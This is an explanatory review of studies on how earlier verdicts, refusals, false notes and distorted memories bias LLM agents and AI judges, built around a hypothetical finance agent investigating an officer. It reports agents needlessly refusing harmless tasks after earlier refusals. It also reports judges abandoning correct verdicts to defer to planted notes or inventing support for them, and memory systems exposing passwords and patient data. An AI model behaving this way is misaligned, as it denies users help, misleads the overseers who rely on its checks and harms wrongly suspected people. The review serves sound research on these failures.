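GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's exact mistake on 81.5% of the 222 misclassified messages when it could see the earlier label, and still did so on 65.8% when the label was hidden. Most of the errors it failed to correct would therefore have remained without any anchoring. Warnings and step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results, while a fresh context removes the earlier label.

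### What a history of refusals does

An agent that has become suspicious of someone may start refusing that person's requests. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested whether earlier refusals make an agent refuse harmless tasks as well. They filled its conversation history with harmful requests, such as one to transfer money to a suspicious account, and followed each with a short refusal. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking a balance or listing files.

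| Model | Harmless tasks refused with no earlier refusals | After 5 refusals | After 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The average rate at which the seven models refused harmless tasks rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. The two Llama models account for much of the rise, and Qwen3 30B's rate hardly changed.

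This history gave the agent a real reason for suspicion, unlike Kapetanovic and colleagues' random scores, so some extra wariness may be reasonable. The experiment cannot separate the influence of the earlier refusals from that of the requests. But the final tasks were harmless in themselves, so each time the agent refused one, it denied the user help and added little safety.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues let agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks and then made a harmful request. The share of harmful requests that the agents handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points. Consistency alone can't explain this effect of history, because an agent that simply repeated its earlier behaviour would have become more willing to comply.

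Other evidence that refusals persist is weaker than it looks. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, ran conversations made up of similar questions and recorded whether the model refused each one. On one set of questions, three models refused an average of 90% of the time just after a refusal and 33% of the time just after an answer. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so a harmful question was likely to be followed by another, and even a model with no memory would show some of this pattern. The persistence faded when the researchers shuffled the questions, which could happen whether the models were influenced by their earlier refusals or were only reacting to each question.

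### Does a longer history make the pull stronger?

In Temkit's main experiment, the bias did not grow as the conversation got longer. Five earlier verdicts moved the next one as much as 50 did, and the correlation between the length of the history and the size of the shift was almost exactly zero. In a further test, five "no" verdicts in a balanced history of 50 had nearly the same effect whether they were at the beginning, at the end or spread throughout.

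Temkit also replaced the earlier verdicts with 50 trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is. The shift in verdicts on code shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the earlier verdicts mattered more than the amount of text.

Temkit tested no history shorter than five items, so the flat result doesn't show whether the effect reaches its full size after one verdict or only after five. Llama's probability of answering "yes" did keep changing between 5 and 50 items. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the average rate of needless refusals rose from 6.6% after five refusals to 9.1% after 20.

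Research on belief drift, the change in a model's expressed opinions as its context fills up, has more mixed results. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion or a reading task. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long political texts.

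When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but the models' actions, measured by which tools they chose for a task, kept changing. An agent might therefore give the same opinion of an officer all year while treating the officer's requests with increasing suspicion.

Geng and colleagues had models read texts of 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Longer conservative texts generally shifted the models more, while progressive texts shifted them early on or not at all. The models started out leaning progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

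The shifts did not seem to depend on specific facts. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each political question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases with conservative texts, the same share as before. A long file written in an accusing tone might also influence an agent even if few of its sentences concerned the event in question, although nobody has tested this with case files.

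It is unclear whether better models will resist the drift. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, reports that more capable models often shifted further, perhaps because they absorb more of what they read. Temkit found that more capable models shifted less after runs of verdicts, at least among the OpenAI models.

Longer context therefore does not always make bias worse, but some kinds of added text do. More verdicts of the same kind seem to add little after the first few, while further arguments or reading can keep shifting a model's judgement.

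Even if the pull stays constant, the harm to the person in the file can grow. In the earlier calculation, misreading five ambiguous events to the same degree raised the probability of theft from 5.7% to 66%. The measured effects suggest slower growth. If a history made a suspicious verdict five percentage points more likely, it would add about one unjustified note for every 20 ambiguous events. At 13.5 points, it would add about one for every seven.

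### What happens inside the model

Researchers have traced the internal effects of anchoring most closely for numbers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. Each question followed an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine showing a number. In a control version, a row of Xs replaced the number.

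They then treated the model as a network of connected parts and ranked the connections by how much of the anchor's influence each seemed to carry. To check the ranking, they ran the control version but replaced the signals in all but the top-ranked connections with signals from the anchored version. If the answer stayed close to the control answer, the top-ranked connections must have carried most of the difference between the two versions. Relatively small sets of connections passed this test.

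Low and high anchor numbers affected nearly the same layers within each model, so Owusu and colleagues think the two share much of their pathway. This pathway was in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. A fix that targets certain layers in one model might therefore fail in another.

Less is known about verdicts and refusals. Simhi and colleagues compared a model's internal states when it refused and when it answered, treating each state as a direction in space. The two directions were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for correct and incorrect factual answers. The researchers suggest that a model's internal state has to change more for it to stop refusing, and often changes only part of the way. This finding is a correlation, and the similarity between neighbouring questions in their conversations is a problem here too.

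Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, may also contribute. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents pay more attention to their own earlier responses as the context grows, while their attention to the user's input stays about the same. However, Temkit's finding that the bias stayed flat suggests that more attention to earlier answers doesn't always give them more influence.

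*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good. It also reports that most failures in long conversations began in an earlier response.

### From verdicts on items to a flag on a person

These studies concern verdicts on code, comments, refund requests and marketing messages. None tested a stored flag about a person, so they don't show how often a finance agent would misread an officer's late login.

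The biggest difference is that a person's past can be real evidence. A random score is unrelated to the text it is attached to, so any change it causes is an error. The March note is some evidence of theft, so if a company's agent became warier after reading it, the company would have to check whether the new event was linked to the note before calling the change a bias.

Some of these results apply better than others to an agent that remembers earlier red flags. Reconsidering the March payment with the old verdict in view is much like reclassifying a message with the old label attached, so the loss of corrections that Kapetanovic and colleagues found is a reasonable warning. Judging a new login beside an old one marked "suspicious" is fairly close to the case of Yao and colleagues' near-copies. Temkit's histories are less comparable because they consisted of unrelated items, which would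 better match the situation of an agent that had spent the morning reviewing other employees.

A real flag would also usually be a sentence that gives a reason, whereas most of these experiments used only a score or a one-word decision. A reason might make the flag more persuasive, or it might help the agent see that the flag has nothing to do with the login.

The experiments also leave most of the feedback loop untested. Researchers generally wrote the histories, so a biased verdict never became part of the context for the next one. As an exception, Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, with their earlier verdicts forming the history. When the items ran from plainly good to plainly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit treats this as drift, but a perfect judge would also have answered "no" more often as the items got worse. When Temkit mixed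 good and bad items, the share showed no significant trend over the conversation.

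## How suspicion changes what an AI investigator looks for and concludes

Most of the models in those experiments could only read what the researchers gave them. A finance agent can open the ledger, look for the missing signature and check whether the supplier exists, so one might expect it to correct a mistaken flag.

### One false note

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with judges, which are models that grade the work of other agents. Companies use judges because agents produce far more work than people can check. Each judge could read a full record of what an agent had done and check the result with tools, for instance by running code, querying a database or searching the web. It then had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers already knew the answer from separate automatic tests.

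Every judge first assessed each item three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ran three more assessments with a one-sentence note in the system prompt that contradicted this verdict, citing an invented review by a domain expert. According to the note, the expert had "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet if the judge had passed the work, or had found every requirement met if the judge had failed it.

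The tasks came from five datasets, covering software repairs, work in a command-line terminal, database changes, file organisation and web research.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with no notes | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
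| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

With the five datasets weighted equally, Opus lost 40% of its correct verdicts, which matches the study's headline figure of "up to 40%". Losses on single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs (10 of 393) to 77% for Qwen on database tasks (36 of 47).

Opus was the most accurate judge without notes but the least accurate when false notes contradicted its correct verdicts, so a company can't tell from a judge's ordinary accuracy whether false notes will mislead it. Sonnet's good result is less certain because Sonnet had also produced the work in the software and terminal datasets, and a model may favour its own work. On the other three datasets, the notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

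If a judge changes a verdict after hearing an expert's opinion, that doesn't prove bias. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are 0.9 × 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.75, or 3 to 1, so a judge with no other information should defer to the expert.

Two of the results are harder to excuse. In a further test, the note came from someone who admitted they had "only skimmed this quickly", and judges still reversed about 8% of their correct verdicts. Many judges also changed their verdict in response to an expert's unexplained opinion after finding decisive evidence themselves, although such an opinion should count for little against that evidence.

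### How the judges reached the wrong verdict

The researchers had other models compare each harmful change with the same judge's assessment without the note, and sort the changes into three kinds.

The most common kind of harmful change was "over-trust", in which the judge reached the right conclusion but deferred to the note instead. It made up 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work anyway: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

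Sometimes the judge found the same facts but gave them different weight. An agent had to find five East Asian string instruments in a museum's collection, and it called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Without the note, the judge treated this as a small inaccuracy and passed the answer, although one of the three assessments failed it. With the note, the judge treated the same name as a factual error and failed the answer. This is similar to the finance agent reinterpreting a late login.

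Judges also invented support for the note. In another case, an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size. The judge confirmed this, but then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would check somewhere else, citing the expert's verdict as a sign of this. Within one session, the judge had inferred a new "fact" from the accusation and used it to support the accusation.

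In the remaining cases, the judge stopped too early. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up 12 and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the real employees and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never counted the real employees and gave the work 95. GPT-OSS and Qwen invented support or stopped early more often than the two Claude models.

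Three people also classified 97 of the harmful changes without seeing the models' labels. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The models labelled 26 of these cases as invention and the people only nine, so the study probably overstates how often judges made things up. Over-trust was the most common problem in both sets of labels.

### Why more checking went with more mistakes

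Opus and Sonnet were more likely to abandon a correct verdict in assessments where they took more steps, but the correlations were weak, at 0.21 and 0.23. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. GPT-OSS and Qwen were less likely to abandon a correct verdict when they took more steps, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.12.

Brown and colleagues think the Claude models used the extra effort to justify the note. In the database case, the judge finished its checks, wrote that it would reconcile them with the expert's claim, and then ran three more. GPT-OSS and Qwen more often went wrong by stopping early, so further steps gave them a better chance of finding the evidence they had missed.

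However, the researchers didn't control how many steps a judge took. Difficult cases may take longer and be easier to overturn, in which case the extra steps did no harm. So the result doesn't show that making an agent investigate further would cause more errors. But a company shouldn't assume that an investigation of its finance chief was fair because it was long.

### Which notes had the most effect

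To compare different wordings, the researchers gave Sonnet records of failed tasks and asked which of seven or nine listed types of error each record contained. They then added a note claiming that all the listed errors were present. The table shows how many of the previously unmarked errors Sonnet marked after the note was added.

| Source or wording of the note | Share of remaining errors newly marked |
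|---|---|
| A domain expert | 79.8% |
| A reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source given | 61.9% |
| An automated checker | 53.5% |
| Another AI judge | 38.1% |
| Automated checker, "definitely" | 62.4% |
| Automated checker, "likely" | 40.9% |
| Automated checker, "appearing to" | 35.3% |
| Automated checker, "possibly" | 21.9% |

The finance agent's own old note is most like a verdict from another AI judge, which was the least influential source but still had a large effect. A request for verification also made a difference. Sonnet marked 65% of the remaining errors when told that an expert had found the errors, compared with 22% when told that the expert's findings should be verified.

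A note had the most effect in the system prompt, at 77%, so memory software that inserts old flags there would put them where they have the most influence. One copy in the record of the agent's work had an effect of 43%, and 25 copies scattered through that record had about the same effect, at 42%. Repeating the claim evidently didn't make Sonnet give it more weight.

Notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five datasets. On web research, they overturned 53%, compared with 14% for notes alleging success. One likely reason is that a claim of success is easier to disprove. A single defect disproves the claim that the work meets every requirement, but the claim that some unnamed requirement is unmet can still be true after any number of successful checks, because the judge may have overlooked something.

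Brown and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the one exception. On software repairs, notes alleging success did more damage (36% against 21%). Those records often included tests that the repaired program had passed, and the researchers suspect that judges are harder to persuade to discount a passed test. They also suspect that the judges may have seen some of these tasks in training. A vague suspicion about a finance chief usually has no equivalent of a passed test, because no number of ordinary logins will disprove a note alleging only that the officer may be hiding something.

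### When the note helped

Some of the judges' original verdicts were wrong, so the notes contradicting them were right by accident. Across all judges and datasets, the notes led judges to correct 477 of 1,041 wrong verdicts (46%) and to abandon 730 of 2,876 correct ones (25%). The higher rate for wrong verdicts may mean that the judges had some ability to tell good notes from bad, or that they were less sure of those verdicts. The notes still did more harm than good because most of the original verdicts were correct.

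About a third of the corrections came from better investigation, which is what a red flag should prompt. In one case, an agent claimed that a film director's published list of favourites included *Fanny and Alexander*, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With a note saying the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't listed and failed the answer. In another 29% of the corrections, the judge only deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had. The warnings and second-pass audit that the researchers tried reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

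### Choosing tests that could prove the suspicion wrong

Brown and colleagues' judges had a specific piece of work to inspect, but an agent investigating a person has to decide which questions to ask. It may choose questions that will leave it suspicious whatever the answers are.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, then proposes other sets of three and learns whether each one fits. Suppose the player guesses that the numbers must rise by two and proposes 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but the real rule is only that the numbers must increase. The answer would be yes under either rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Proposing 1, 2, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers break the guessed rule but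 fit the real one.

The researchers ran the game with 11 versions of language models, for up to 45 turns each. Without special prompting, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Most models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Qwen3-32B, when allowed to reason at length, ran about one test that contradicted its guess for every seven that agreed with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, ran about two for every three. When the researchers prompted the six models that reasoned at length to consider counterexamples or opposites, their average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

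Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but it didn't produce better tests. The model's ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests was lower than without reasoning, so Qwen must have somehow made better use of the answers.

A test that the player expects to pass can still be unbiased, because it can fail and reveal the mistake if the real rule is narrower than the guess. In the finance case, an agent that suspects the March supplier is fictitious might look for signs that it has no premises. The agent is looking for confirmation, but the search could easily clear the officer. Searching for more late logins is a worse test, because most finance chiefs have some, honest or not.

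### Searching with the wrong answer in mind

In Wason's game, every proposal gets a clear answer, but a search engine returns a list of documents. The agent has to find the ones that contradict its guess, open them and accept their evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded these steps separately. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and asked questions such as who had written a certain set of tables. In one condition, the user added a wrong name, said they weren't sure of it and asked the model to check.

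| Model | Accuracy lost with the wrong name (percentage points) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Found opposing documents less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Found opposing documents less often |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Found them but opened them less often |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | Opened them and still answered wrongly |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | Opened them and still answered wrongly |
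| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | Opened them and still answered wrongly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

The search tool matched keywords, so a model that searched for the suggested name tended to get documents containing it. This may explain part of the loss for the two GPT models, rather than a tendency to avoid opposing evidence. But company search tools often match keywords too, so an agent that searches the email archive for the officer's name and "irregular" will mostly find messages from people who thought something was irregular.

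Sycophancy could also explain the effects, since the user had supplied the wrong name. The effects were smaller and less consistent when models stated their own first guess before searching. A finance agent's suspicion may therefore bias its searches less if the agent formed it alone than if a manager suggested it.

Earlier work on a mistaken theory also made some models less likely to switch to a productive line of inquiry. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten fruitless searches or an equally long record of neutral ones. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the fruitless one. The rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven other models. Describing the record as another assistant's work rather than the model's own made no detectable difference, so giving an old investigation to a new agent may not help if the new agent reads the old log.

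Even swapping two documents on the first page of search results, so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first, made nine of ten models clearly more likely to give that answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence and didn't have to search, the researchers detected an order effect in only one. The order of evidence shouldn't matter, but it apparently has more influence on an agent that decides as it goes along when to stop reading than on one that has all the evidence from the start.

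Finding opposing evidence did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers told MiniMax to search for evidence against its leading answer, it opened opposing documents 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points.

### Revising a belief when the evidence is already there

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models the evidence one fact at a time, without having them search for it. The puzzles resemble a familiar example: birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety probably flies, but that conclusion no longer holds once we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The puzzles used invented words in place of birds and penguins, so the models had to rely on the stated rules. After each new fact, the model said whether the conclusion still held.

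In cases where a model already accepted the conclusion, the researchers compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table gives the difference for some of the models. "General rules" are puzzles about what is normally true, and "categories" are puzzles about which properties a group passes on to its members.

| Model | Gap on general rules (percentage points) | Gap on categories (percentage points) |
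|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

On general rules, GPT-5.1 gave up its conclusion only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated it. Some models recognised that the new fact counted against the conclusion but kept it anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly described 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but changed its answer for only 20% of them. Brown and colleagues' judges did much the same when they confirmed that the work was correct and then failed it.

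Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but a model that always repeated its previous answer would also produce it. Such a model would score 100% on supporting facts, which require no change of answer, and 0% on defeating facts, which do, even if it had no preference for evidence on its own side. The experiment can't distinguish this habit from confirmation bias. The difference hardly matters to someone under suspicion, because an agent with either tendency would still suspect the officer after the second signature turned up.

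Extended reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one model, and GPT-5-mini still had a gap of 67 points on general rules even though it also reasons before answering. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 seemed to show no bias on general rules, but its gap rose to 26 points when the researchers reversed the order of the two questions they asked after each fact.

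### A lower threshold or better discrimination

Suppose a finance agent catches more thieves after it starts reading old flags. It may have become better at telling thieves from honest officers, which psychologists call better discrimination, or it may have lowered its threshold, so that it needs less evidence to accuse anyone.

The 525 invented officers with a missing signature, 30 of them thieves, show how to tell the difference.

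| Reviewer | Thieves accused | Honest officers accused | Share of the accused who are thieves | Likelihood ratio of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 30 (60%) | 99 of 495 (20%) | 15% | 3 |
| With a lower threshold | 24 of 30 (80%) | 198 of 495 (40%) | 11% | 2 |
| With better discrimination | 24 of 30 (80%) | 99 of 495 (20%) | 20% | 4 |

Both changes catch six more thieves. The lower threshold also accuses 99 more honest officers, which nobody would notice by counting only the thieves.

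Lowering the threshold can be reasonable if the company only wants to ask for a missing document. But an accusation from a reviewer with a lower threshold is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 2 instead of 3, so anyone who later reads "the agent judged this login suspicious" needs to know what threshold the agent used.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can separate the two changes. The study gave eight models 435 pieces of software with a known security flaw and 435 without it. The prompts included a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE", whether or not it had the flaw. The table shows how much more often each model flagged code labelled "VULNERABLE" than code labelled "SAFE".

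| Model | Change for flawed code (percentage points) | Change for sound code (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| Llama 4 | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 |

The suspicious label led Sonnet to flag 122 more flawed pieces of code and 141 more sound ones. The researchers also varied the supposed author and the framing of the task. Across all these tests, each percentage point increase in the detection rate came with an increase of about 0.99 points in the false alarm rate, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold for flagging code. GPT-5.2 and Mistral were less likely to flag code after reading that it was vulnerable, and the researchers could not explain why.

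Some of the apparently correct changes were also lucky. In one test that included a description of the author, GPT-5.2 changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable on code that really was flawed. It identified the flaw in only two cases, and in five it described a problem that wasn't there.

An important weakness of this evidence is that the models could barely tell flawed code from sound code, so they had little skill for a label to improve or damage. Half the code was flawed, and when the models called something vulnerable they were right only 49% to 55% of the time, little better than chance. The experiment does show that the label failed to prompt the careful inspection that would have helped. A flag might do more good on a task that the agent can already perform well, as it did with the director's favourite films.

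The label changed detection more for flaws that a model could find only by reasoning about what the program does (17 percentage points on average) than for flaws with an obvious pattern (10 points). This agrees with Temkit's finding that earlier verdicts matter most when a model is unsure. Softer wording did not reliably reduce the effect. For five of the models, saying that the code "did not pass" its checks shifted detection by about 8 points, the same as calling it "VULNERABLE". In Brown and colleagues' study, by contrast, Sonnet's response depended heavily on how certain the note sounded.

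### Specific accusations are easier to check

A suspicious label may sometimes affect more than the threshold. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models false notes about particular operations in a program, again using pairs of flawed and repaired code. They told the models either that the repaired code lacked a specific safety check it actually had (a false alarm) or that the flawed code had a check it actually lacked (a false assurance). They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation.

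Notes containing false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed code from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the code. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers after a false alarm and in 28% after a false assurance. Across 11 model configurations, false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

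The model could check both kinds of note. When the researchers asked it directly to verify every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A finance agent with the same tendency might clear an honest officer and then dismiss a real warning about a dishonest one.

These results seem to contradict Brown and colleagues, whose notes alleging failure usually did more damage than notes alleging success. The content of the notes probably explains the difference, although the tasks also differed and nobody has varied the content alone. Brown and colleagues' note alleged that "some" requirements were unmet, which gave the judge nowhere specific to look. Liu and Gao's alarms named an operation and the check it supposedly lacked. A note saying that the March payment has no second signature is similarly easy to check, and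 an agent that looks for the signature may find it. If the note says only that the officer's behaviour is concerning, the agent has nothing specific to check.

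## What happens when suspicion is written into long-term memory

The finance agent's March note is specific enough to check, but it may not stay that way. Memory software condenses, merges and selects notes long before anyone acts on them, and each step can remove part of the original.

### How a missing signature becomes a "history"

The table follows the note through an invented but unremarkable memory system.

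| Step | Text in memory afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a note in March | "Payment to new supplier approved without a second signature" | The note leaves out the possible innocent reasons |
| It condenses the month's notes in April | "Finance chief skipped the second signature on a supplier payment" | An absence has become a deliberate act |
| It merges related notes in September | "Finance chief has bypassed payment controls, including signatures and approval limits" | One irregular event and one ambiguous event have become a pattern |
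| It shortens the profile to save space | "Has a history of bypassing controls" | The date, the amount and the supplier have gone |
| A colleague finds the signature in October | "Has a history of bypassing controls" | The company deletes the March note, but the later sentence survives |

Each line is a passable summary of the one before it, but the last contains nothing a reviewer could check, and it sounds worse. Someone who took "a history" to mean two separate unsigned payments would put the probability of theft at about 27%, while the one real irregularity supports 5.7%.

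### How a wrong guess gets into the record

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how an assistant's picture of a person develops. They simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as occupation and health insurance, taken from a US census survey. One model played the user through 80 conversations. Another played the assistant and summarised each conversation. In one condition, the assistant read all its earlier summaries before each new conversation.

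The assistant was usually right about the user, but about 3% of its responses repeated a wrong value from an earlier session. The table shows what happened to those errors. For the second column, the researchers told users not to state their attributes and filtered out messages that stated them.

| Outcome of a wrong value | Users free to talk about themselves | Users not stating their attributes |
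|---|---|---|
| The user corrected it | 31% | 3% |
| The user declined to discuss it | 1% | 9% |
| The user let it pass | 68% | 88% |
| The new summary recorded it | 45% | 68% |
| The assistant inferred it again at the next check | 33% | 52% |

The researchers had told the assistant to summarise only what the user said and to leave out its own assumptions, but the instruction evidently wasn't enough to keep them out.

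People rarely interrupt a useful answer to correct a wrong assumption made in passing. In a small pilot, eight real people left 80% of the assistant's references to their personal details uncorrected, although nobody checked how many of those references were wrong. Suppose the finance agent writes to the officer, "Since you skipped the second signature in March, please attach both this time." The officer attaches both and doesn't mention March. In its next summary, the agent could easily present the skipped signature as something the officer had accepted.

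Declining to answer did not help much either. Among users who did not state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time and those with insurance 7% of the time, so a refusal was some evidence of being uninsured, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But after a refusal, the assistant's accuracy about insured users fell from 90% to 71%. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so the refusals may not have caused the whole drop. An honest officer who declines to discuss an old payment, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, could face the same problem.

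Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the process reinforces itself. For ten sessions, they removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies. If a mention affected only the user's next message, removing it should have prevented only the disclosures in that message. Disclosures fell by 2.3 times that amount, so each mention had also made later mentions more likely. This is good evidence of a self-reinforcing loop through an assistant's memory. However, most of the information in the loop was true, and none of it was an accusation.

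### Tentative labels and merged facts

Condensing notes saves space partly by dropping words such as "possibly". An assistant may then treat an early, tentative impression as a settled diagnosis. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "historical label fixation" and lists it among 36 ways that flawed memories can mislead an assistant. In its example, a user with a record of anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired and talks very fast during bursts of activity. Those can be signs of mania, but the assistant only suggests more of the coping strategies it had recommended for anxiety.

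The researchers wrote three questions for each of the 36 types and gave nine models a mix of sound and misleading notes with each question. On average, the models made the error that the notes encouraged in 76% of their first answers. The notes accounted for much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong on 67% of the questions with the notes and 27% without them.

The models then stored their answers and answered two more rounds of related questions. By the third round the error rate was 75%, so storing bad answers had not raised it on average. But when a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. A manager who thanks the finance agent for every warning and complains when it finds nothing might have a similar effect.

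These rates combine all 36 types, and three questions would be too few to show much about label fixation alone. The researchers also planted the misleading notes themselves, so the experiment shows what models do with a bad label, not how often they create one.

Summaries can also combine true facts into a false one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose memory software processed two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The summary gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved. Combining a missing signature with a changed approval limit to get "bypassed payment controls" is much the same mistake.

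### Notes that turn up where they don't belong

A distorted note does no harm until it returns to the context. Many consumer assistants bring it back in every conversation, because they usually start by inserting a fixed list of memories into the system prompt, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A false note also had the most effect there in Brown and colleagues' experiment with judges.

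Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of memories about a user, along with requests. When the memories were irrelevant to the request, they distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. When the answer should not have depended on the user's beliefs, the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and requests that cause these failures, so the rates would be much too high for ordinary conversations.

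Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether the problem grows as memory fills. They fed office assistants long streams of emails and other routine work. After every 200 items, they froze the memory and tested the assistants with the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if the unsafe answer could be traced to memory and the same model without memory answered safely. The second condition was necessary because real emails from the energy company Enron became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so even an assistant with no memory made more mistakes over time.

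On two invented sets of office work, failure rates reached roughly 30% to 50% for the memory systems that searched the past most widely. A system that kept only recent material usually stayed between 10% and 20%. The 40 requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, but a random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

Most of these failures didn't involve suspicion. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice put one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another. A memory system that confuses two patients with the same illness might also attach a flag to the wrong officer when two officers have paid the same supplier, but the researchers didn't test that.

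Another part of the study is closer to the case of the finance agent, which relied on its own notes. The researchers tested software agents that had written themselves instructions for a routine job, and following those instructions exposed passwords. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as the researchers added unrelated routine notes to their memory, and no agent pointed out the problem.

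### When a correction fails to take effect

An assistant can rely on an old note even when newer information plainly corrects it. In another of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an email thread contained the right postcode for an address, but the assistant used the outdated one from its memory.

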